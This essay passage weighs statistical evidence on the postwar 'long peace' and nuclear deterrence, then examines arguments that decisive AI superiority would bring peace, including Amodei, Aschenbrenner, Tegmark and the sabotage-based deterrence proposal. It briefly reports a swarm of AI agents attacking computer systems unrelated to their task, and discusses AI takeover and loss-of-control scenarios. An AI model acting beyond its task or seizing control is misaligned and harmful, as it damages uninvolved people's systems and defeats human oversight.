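Clauset then simulated histories in which nothing about war changed. He kept each war's starting year but drew its size at random from the historical record. About 62 per cent of these histories had a stretch at least as long and as quiet as the one after 1940.

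Long quiet periods are common in the simulations because wars vary so much in size. Among the bigger wars, the probability of a war with x deaths is roughly proportional to x^−1.53, so about three in ten wars that pass a given size also pass ten times that size. A few enormous wars account for most of the deaths, and decades can go by without one. Clauset's model gives a 43 per cent chance of a war at least as deadly as the Second World War in any hundred years.

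University of Colorado Boulder's *Nothing unusual about 'the long peace' since WWII* (2018) quotes an estimate that the postwar peace must hold for "at least another 100–140 years" to become statistically significant. People have announced a lasting peace too early before. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of prediction methods, quotes a nineteenth-century writer who, just after a new war had ended nearly forty years of peace, called that peace "unparalleled".

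Clauset accepts that his method could miss a modest change in 1945. He said in Nautilus' *Why Our Postwar Long Peace Is Fragile* that a model with information about who fought, where and why might detect one sooner. His test also counts large wars between any states, such as Iran and Iraq, so a real peace between nuclear rivals could exist without showing up in his totals.

Other statisticians do find a change. Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, modelled the whole range of battle deaths instead of only the largest wars, and put the most likely break at 1950. *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources* (2026) reports that 1939 and 1965 are also plausible on the same data. A break around 1950 would fit Waltz's argument, because it comes a year after the first Soviet test, but it would also fit Mueller's.

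### Smaller wars under the nuclear threat

Even if nuclear weapons prevent all-out war, they may make lesser wars more likely. The political scientist Glenn Snyder argued in 1965 that once both sides feel sure neither will start a nuclear war, each can risk a limited war, an idea known as the stability-instability paradox. Trager (2024), in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, reaches a matching result with a formal model, in which conventional war becomes much less likely when either side has an incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons. A government may therefore have to choose between lowering the risk of nuclear war and lowering the risk of conventional war.

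India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. The following spring Pakistani soldiers, some disguised as local militants, occupied mountain posts near Kargil on the Indian side of the line that divides Kashmir. India retook most of the heights with infantry, artillery and aircraft, and Pakistan withdrew the rest of its men in July under American pressure. More than a thousand people died, by the usual counts.

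India ordered its forces not to cross the dividing line, which made the fighting harder for them. Bailo and Goldsmith (2021), in *No paradox here?*, set out two rival explanations for the order. Paul Kapur relies on the Indian army chief, who said political leaders wanted international support. Šumit Ganguly thinks an angry public and a coming election would have outweighed world opinion, and that India held back because Pakistan had nuclear weapons. Bailo and Goldsmith don't think the evidence can settle which explanation is right.

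In 2025 India was less restrained. Gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam in Indian-held Kashmir on 22 April, and India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May India fired missiles at targets in both Pakistan and Pakistani-held Kashmir. The two sides fought for four days with aircraft, drones, missiles and artillery, and struck each other's air bases. Dozens of people died before the two governments agreed to a ceasefire on 10 May. Both stopped well short of full-scale war, but their nuclear weapons had not prevented missile strikes on either country's heartland.

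The two countries had apparently not fought on that scale again by November 2026. Rahmati (2026) reported that month, in *Pakistan Minister to Visit India for SCO Forum After Three Years*, that Pakistan's climate minister would make a rare visit to New Delhi. Pakistan's more recent fighting has been with Afghanistan, which has no nuclear weapons. Pakistan said its air strikes around the start of October had killed 22 militants, while the Afghan government said they had killed nine civilians (Outlook India, *Pakistan Strikes Afghanistan, Claims 22 Militants Killed*, 2026).

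Nuclear states have fought many such wars, including the American war in Vietnam and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Steward (2017), in *Assessing the Uncertainty of Nuclear Deterrence*, calculates that nuclear states made up an average of under 4 per cent of the world's states after 1946 but took part in about 20 per cent of its wars. Nuclear weapons also do not always protect their owners from attack. Egypt and Syria attacked Israeli forces in 1973, and Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982.

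### What the comparisons of pairs can show

Several researchers have tested the nuclear peace hypothesis by comparing pairs of states, year by year. In *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis*, Rauchhaus (2009) found that the odds of war drop steeply when both states have nuclear weapons, by his estimate some 2.7 million times, and rise when only one does. He also found that nuclear pairs take more risks in lesser disputes, which supports the stability-instability paradox.

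That enormous number is an artefact of the standard calculation, which has no finite answer when one group has no wars, so software may report an arbitrary huge one. *Separation and Rare Events* (Beiser-McGrath, 2020) reports that Rauchhaus's data contain 805 yearly observations of pairs in which both states had nuclear weapons, with no wars, and about 454,800 observations of other pairs, with 62 wars. If the nuclear pairs had fought at the same rate as the others, they would have had about 0.11 wars (805 × 62 ÷ 454,814), so a count of zero is hardly surprising.

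A common correction adds half a case to each group. This gives the nuclear pairs half a war, and because there are so few nuclear pairs, their war rate comes out about four and a half times as high as that of other pairs. Beiser-McGrath uses the example to warn that the correction can reverse the apparent effect.

Bell and Miller (2015), in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, used methods better suited to rare events and found no significant difference between nuclear pairs and others. Steward shows how much the estimate depends on whether Kargil counts as a war, which itself depends on roughly a hundred deaths. If Kargil is excluded, non-nuclear pairs are about 1.6 times as likely to fight as nuclear ones, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.09 to 30. If it is included, non-nuclear pairs are about half as likely to fight, with an interval from 0.08 to 3.

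The choice of comparison also matters, because most pairs of states would never fight anyway. Bailo and Goldsmith doubt that we could learn much about India and Pakistan from a nuclear Botswana and Costa Rica. They compared three hostile pairs (India and Pakistan, China and India, North Korea and the United States) with artificial counterparts built from the records of other pairs. Only one of the three fitted the paradox. In *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, Atwell and Logan (2026) think that earlier researchers overlooked indirect conflict, and find that nuclear pairs are significantly more likely to engage in it.

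The studies also don't support the idea that one side's advantage brings peace. When only one state in a pair has nuclear weapons, Rauchhaus finds more war, while Bell and Miller find more low-level conflict but no more war. Suh (2023), in *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?*, objects that Bell and Miller's result depends heavily on including every possible pair of states, but doesn't find that a nuclear monopoly makes a pair more peaceful either.

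### A false alarm in 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning centre south of Moscow received a satellite alarm that the United States had launched a missile. Alarms for four more launches followed within minutes. Relations between the two countries were already very bad, and three weeks earlier a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, killing all 269 people aboard.

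Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. American missiles would take about half an hour to arrive. Petrov thought that a real first strike would use hundreds of missiles rather than five, and he did not trust the new satellite system. He reported a false alarm before he could be certain. Ground radar never picked up any missiles, and investigators later blamed the alarm on sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

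Much of the detail comes from Petrov's own interviews, though a retired Soviet general also described the incident. Petrov could not have launched anything himself, and his superiors might well have waited for radar confirmation. Still, although the threat of mutual annihilation gave both governments strong reason to be cautious, they had almost no time to check a warning of attack. Fear of retaliation does little to restrain a government that mistakenly believes the enemy's missiles are already in the air.

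No such episode has ended in nuclear war, but this is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Steward considers three crises in which he thinks nuclear war was a serious possibility: Cuba in 1962, the Middle East in 1973 and Kargil in 1999. If each had a 10 per cent chance of ending in nuclear war, the chance of getting through all three without one would still have been 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 per cent.

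### The armies that stayed

Nobel also expected nations to disband their troops, but they did not. The superpowers kept large armies facing each other in Germany for four decades. The world's nuclear stockpile grew to about 70,000 warheads in 1986 and is now about 12,000.

Nuclear weapons did not replace soldiers, because few enemies would believe a threat of mutual destruction over a border post. Governments still wanted troops for the smaller fights the bomb did not prevent. The United States cut its forces from about twelve million people in 1945 to about one and a half million in 1947 because the Second World War had ended, and the number rose above three million again during the Korean War. Costa Rica did abolish its army in 1948, after a civil war.

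## Claims that decisive AI will bring peace, and the use of Nobel's case against them

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed that a coalition of democracies secure peace by gaining a clear advantage in powerful AI, "even just a temporary one". The coalition would build quickly, keep advanced chips from its adversaries, use AI for "robust military superiority", and share the benefits with countries that supported it. Its worst adversaries would end up isolated, and would do better to accept the benefits than to "fight a superior foe". Amodei called this an entente, and hoped it might lead to an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the year the Soviet Union fell. The physicist Max Tegmark quotes the essay's main passage in a hostile reply, *The Hopium Wars* (2024).

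Unlike Nobel's, this peace needs one coalition that nobody can beat, so its closest nuclear precedent is the American monopoly of 1945 to 1949.

### The case for a commanding lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a blunter case in 2024. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he argues that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, will give its owner "a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". He compares this advantage to that of the American-led forces in the 1991 Gulf War, which had better sensors and guided weapons and routed a large Iraqi army with few losses.

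Aschenbrenner also wants the United States to lead for the sake of safety, because a country that is far ahead can slow down without being overtaken when its own systems look dangerous. Once it is clear that the United States will win, he would offer China a deal. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and China would accept rules against spreading the technology.

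Alex Karp runs Palantir, which sells data and targeting software to armed forces. In *The Technological Republic* (2025), he and Nicholas Zamiska argue that the atomic age of deterrence is ending and that one built on AI is about to begin. They want American engineers to work on weapons because adversaries will not stop to debate the ethics. Karp's argument depends only on ordinary deterrence, not on superintelligence or an enemy that cannot resist. But he wants the deterrence to come from better American software, so the peace he expects also depends on one side's superiority. He and Zamiska credit American power with preventing a great-power war since 1945, but that is only one of several explanations for the Long Peace.

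### What Amodei has kept of the entente

By January 2026 Amodei was writing more about what could go wrong. In *The Adolescence of Technology* he asks readers to imagine 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, who appear somewhere around 2027 and work much faster than anyone else. He thinks such a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to. He also worries about a dictator or company controlling it.

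He still thought democracies should arm themselves with AI. According to a summary of the essay by The Decoder, a technology news site, he would use it to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside" but would absolutely rule out mass surveillance and propaganda at home. He also worried that autonomous weapons would leave too few "fingers on the button". A critic in the magazine Current Affairs said he had a simplistic view of the world in which good democracies must stop bad autocracies.

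In September 2026 Amodei called for a slowdown. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) gives two reasons. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and in an incident involving OpenAI and the model-hosting company Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies in democracies agree on limits, and that democratic governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

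Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, reports that Amodei would let democracies slow down only by the amount of their lead over China, because Chinese developers who got ahead could "militarily dominate democracies". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei called a pause infeasible and undesirable and repeated that authoritarian states must not build AI first. He wants to coordinate with China on safety and keep the export controls.

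Amodei now needs the lead for two conflicting purposes. If American companies use up a year's lead on safety work, it can no longer give them military superiority. Aschenbrenner's argument has the same problem.

### A peace kept by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect rivals to attack any bid for dominance before it succeeds. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was running the data company Scale AI when they published their proposal in March 2025. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A state that sees a rival close to a decisive advantage could start with spying and hidden cyberattacks on the rival's training runs, then attack its power supply and, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. Because both sides' projects are exposed to such attacks, neither can expect to win the race outright, and both have a reason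 to hold back.

Of these arguments, only theirs resembles Nobel's, because in it both sides are vulnerable. But the destruction each side threatens is much less terrible, since losing a data centre means only financial loss and months of delay. A threat to wreck one is therefore easier to believe than a threat of nuclear war, but less frightening, and a government that thinks superintelligence would let it dominate the world may accept the risk.

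Sabotage also differs from nuclear retaliation in its timing, because a nuclear state can wait until it has been attacked, whereas a saboteur has to act before the rival's system is finished. The saboteur needs to know where the project is and how far it has got, but a developer can hide its progress or spread the work over many sites. Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments to spell out in advance what they would attack and to put data centres far from cities, to make sabotage less likely to lead to war. These measures would help, but peace would still depend on each side correctly judging the other's secret research.

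### Who invokes Nobel, and against what

The Diplomat's *Alfred Nobel, Technology, and the End of War* (2021) uses Nobel against faith in military technology in general. It argues that few people still expected new weapons to make war too destructive to consider. Dynamite, machine guns and nuclear bombs had increased the scale of destruction, but newer weapons were mostly faster and more accurate. People had therefore replaced Nobel's hope with another fantasy, that wars could be so quick and precise that they would hardly hurt the side with the better technology. The article's counterexample is Afghanistan, where coalition forces repeatedly hit civilians despite excellent intelligence and air power.

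The article does not discuss AI supremacy, but its distinction applies well to the later arguments. Amodei and Aschenbrenner expect AI to make resistance pointless, not to make war too terrible to fight, so their view is closer to the newer fantasy than to Nobel's.

In *Maybe there's a pattern here?*, the blogger dynomight groups Nobel with Gatling and other inventors whose work armies adopted. One is Alberto Santos-Dumont, the Brazilian aviation pioneer, who hoped during the First World War that a fleet of aeroplanes would keep European powers away from the Americas. He later asked the League of Nations to ban aircraft as weapons. The essay wrongly credits Nobel with cordite, the powder his company sued over, and repeats the doubtful remark about bacteria. It never mentions AI and leaves readers to infer the pattern, though one commenter asks, "Is this about AI?"

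Neither piece uses Nobel's case to argue against AI supremacy. Dynomight's account of the physicist Leo Szilard is a closer parallel to the AI race. Like Amodei, Szilard wanted the better side to get the technology first. He feared what Hitler might do with nuclear weapons, and in 1939 he helped persuade the American government to work on them. By July 1945 Germany had lost, and Szilard was circulating a petition against using the bomb on Japan unless Japan had first heard the terms and refused to surrender. The United States had built the bomb first, as he had wanted, but he had no say in its use, and the government went ahead with the bombing.

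### Losing control of the winning system

Tegmark's main objection is that the winning AI may be under nobody's control. He argues that the winner of an ordinary arms race ends up better off than the loser. He calls the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do essentially all mental work at least as well as people, a "suicide race", because both sides lose if either one finishes. He thinks the entente strategy would virtually guarantee that China raced too, and that both sides would then cut corners on safety. He thought researchers were much closer to building AGI than to controlling it.

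Tegmark proposes that governments hold AGI back until its developers can give numerical safety guarantees, as makers of drugs and jet engines do. Meanwhile, companies could develop "tool AI", controllable systems for particular jobs such as finding drugs or driving cars. He expects the United States and China to adopt such safety standards separately, out of self-interest, and then press other countries to follow.

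Amodei replies that developers can build AI safely, and says his company would stop if it came to believe otherwise. A reader of Tegmark's essay gave another reason for their disagreement, which is that someone who thinks permanent authoritarian rule is likelier than a loss of control will accept more technical risk to prevent it. The events of 2026 have moved Amodei somewhat closer to Tegmark's view. He now fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet, and he wants developers to slow down. But he would still want them to race if the alternative were a Chinese lead, and Tegmark thinks the danger comes from racing.

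### Whether nuclear weapons would still deter

The winner's rivals might also still have nuclear weapons. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, a commentary on the Institute for Law and AI's website, Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue that if AGI leaves nuclear deterrence intact, the country that wins the race will not rule the world, because it cannot safely invade a state that could destroy it in return. If instead AGI can disable nuclear arsenals, they argue, the race becomes very dangerous whoever is ahead.

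Aschenbrenner thinks a superintelligence could find an enemy's nuclear weapons with better sensors and disable them with swarms of tiny drones. Amodei worries in his January essay that AI might track submarines or attack early-warning satellites. Goldstein and Salib are less sure, because the weapons use old technology and are not connected to networks that an attacker could hack. Submarines also hide in a vast ocean, and physics limits how far engine noise carries through churning water. The systems that pass on launch orders may be easier to attack.

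Goldstein and Salib suggest that a government afraid of being disarmed might give more officers the power to launch, or build a "dead hand" that fires automatically unless someone keeps cancelling it. A weaker state might threaten to blow up a hidden stockpile on its own soil, which could cause a nuclear winter. Each of these steps would make the state harder to disarm and an accidental war more likely. The false alarm of 1983 would have been far more dangerous with a dead hand in place of Stanislav Petrov.

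Even if deterrence holds, Goldstein and Salib expect the country leading in AI to win proxy wars more easily and therefore to start more of them, since nobody would launch nuclear weapons over a distant ally. They conclude that a United States that lost the race could still defend its own territory but could no longer police the globe. That outcome would not be very peaceful. It would be an unequal version of the stability-instability paradox, in which nuclear deterrence between major powers makes smaller wars more likely.

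### A rival that sees the window closing

A rival does not need to know whether AI can disarm it. It only has to think the chance is high enough, as a toy example of preventive war shows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the rival values the present balance of power at 60, subjection to the leader at 10 and fighting now at 30. Let r be the chance, in the rival's opinion, that the leader gains a decisive advantage. Waiting is then worth

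(1 − r) × 60 + r × 10 = 60 − 50r

and fighting looks better once r exceeds 0.6. This is Moltke's reasoning in 1914, with AI in place of Russian rearmament. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning by the research group FP Analytics that China might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI work if it thought that American companies were close to AGI. To China, he writes, an overwhelming American lead could look like "a closing window". So when Americans announce that their lead will be decisive, they raise r for any rival that believes them.

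Defenders of the entente can reply that subjection need not be so bad. Credible guarantees and a share of the benefits would raise its value, and raising that value from 10 to 25 would change the calculation a good deal.

| Rival's estimate of r | Value of waiting, subjection worth 10 | Value of waiting, subjection worth 25 | Value of fighting now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 45 | 49.5 | 30 |
| 0.6 | 30 | 39 | 30 |
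| 0.9 | 15 | 28.5 | 30 |

The rival now fights only if r exceeds about 0.86, and it would never fight if subjection were worth more than 30. Amodei's offer of shared benefits and Aschenbrenner's promise of non-interference would both work this way. Their weakness is credibility, because a leader with a decisive advantage could break any promise. The political scientist James Fearon showed in 1995 that states may fight when one of them is about to grow stronger and cannot bind itself to keep its promises afterwards. Aschenbrenner would also make his offer only once an American victory was clear, when r would already be high.

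Nuclear weapons favour the leader in this example. If fighting now means nuclear war, the rival may consider that worse than subjection, in which case it will wait whatever r is. Sabotage is more tempting than war. If the rival values a cyberattack on the leader's data centres at 45, it will act once r passes 0.3, which is why Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect sabotage rather than open war.

The lead may not last, either. Bauschard asks what a country leads in and for how long. One country may have the best model while the other has more robots and factories, and the next model release may change who is ahead. An advantage that disappears in a few months is enough to frighten a rival but not to disarm it. Amodei's September essay contains a possible reply, which is that a small head start might grow quickly if AI increasingly builds its successors. Nobody yet knows whether a lead would grow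 or shrink.

Vagle (2026) argues in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap* that people who fear a Chinese victory overestimate what China can do. The title refers to the late 1950s, when many Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in missiles. If Vagle is right, the United States has more room to slow down than Amodei allows, but China has more reason to worry about the American lead.

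### Where AI is like Nobel's weapons, and where it is not

People who predict that AI will bring peace often profit from building AI, as arms makers profited from weapons. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's company was winning the AI race and preparing to go public when he published his plan for the industry. Karp's company sells the military software that he says will deter war. These interests are a reason to check their arguments closely, but they don't make the arguments wrong. Amodei is also asking for rules that would slow his own company. Nobel had less of a conflict of interest, since most of his fortune did not come from arms.

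Amodei and Nobel also both predicted how others would react. Nobel expected nations to recoil from war in horror, and Amodei expected isolated adversaries to see that they were better off taking his bargain. Governments did not recoil from war in 1914 or 1939, and Stalin responded to the American nuclear monopoly by building his own bomb. Tegmark's forecast that China will race if the West does fits that record of imitation.

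Differences between shells and AI weaken the comparison. A shell gives power by killing or threatening to kill, but AI can also make its owner richer or help a government watch and persuade people. A country could also lose its freedom to AI without a battle. Anthropic argues that authoritarian rulers have always needed human enforcers, and that powerful AI may remove that need.

AI might also disarm a rival by breaking into its command systems or finding its submarines. The American bombs of 1948 could do neither, so the failure of the nuclear monopoly to subdue the Soviet Union is weak evidence about a monopoly on superintelligence. This difference helps Aschenbrenner's case more than any other. The third difference, which hurts his case, is that AI can choose its own targets. Dynamite could go off by accident, but the agents in the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident attacked systems that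 nobody had told them to attack. A government that builds such a system to secure its own dominance might lose power to the system instead.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The alternative to a commanding lead or mutual sabotage is agreement, which Nobel had also come to favour by 1893. The United States and China made some progress towards it in the autumn of 2026. In September, their presidents agreed to open a line of communication about AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and accepted the need for "minimum guardrails", BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports. The United States had tightened its limits on advanced chip exports to China just before the meeting.

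The next day Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen points out that neither government has explained how this will work (*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Euronews reported that Trump also rejected global regulation of AI, while Xi called for cooperation on safety (*Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

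A rule that keeps humans in military decisions could prevent an accident like the one Petrov may have averted. It does not limit how far either country can get ahead, so it would not change r in the toy example. To lower r, both countries would have to hold back their most advanced systems and let each other verify it. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will refuse any deal to pace AI that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States will need threats as well as offers to get a mutual deal. Amodei wants such coordination too, but he would keep the export controls that slow China down.
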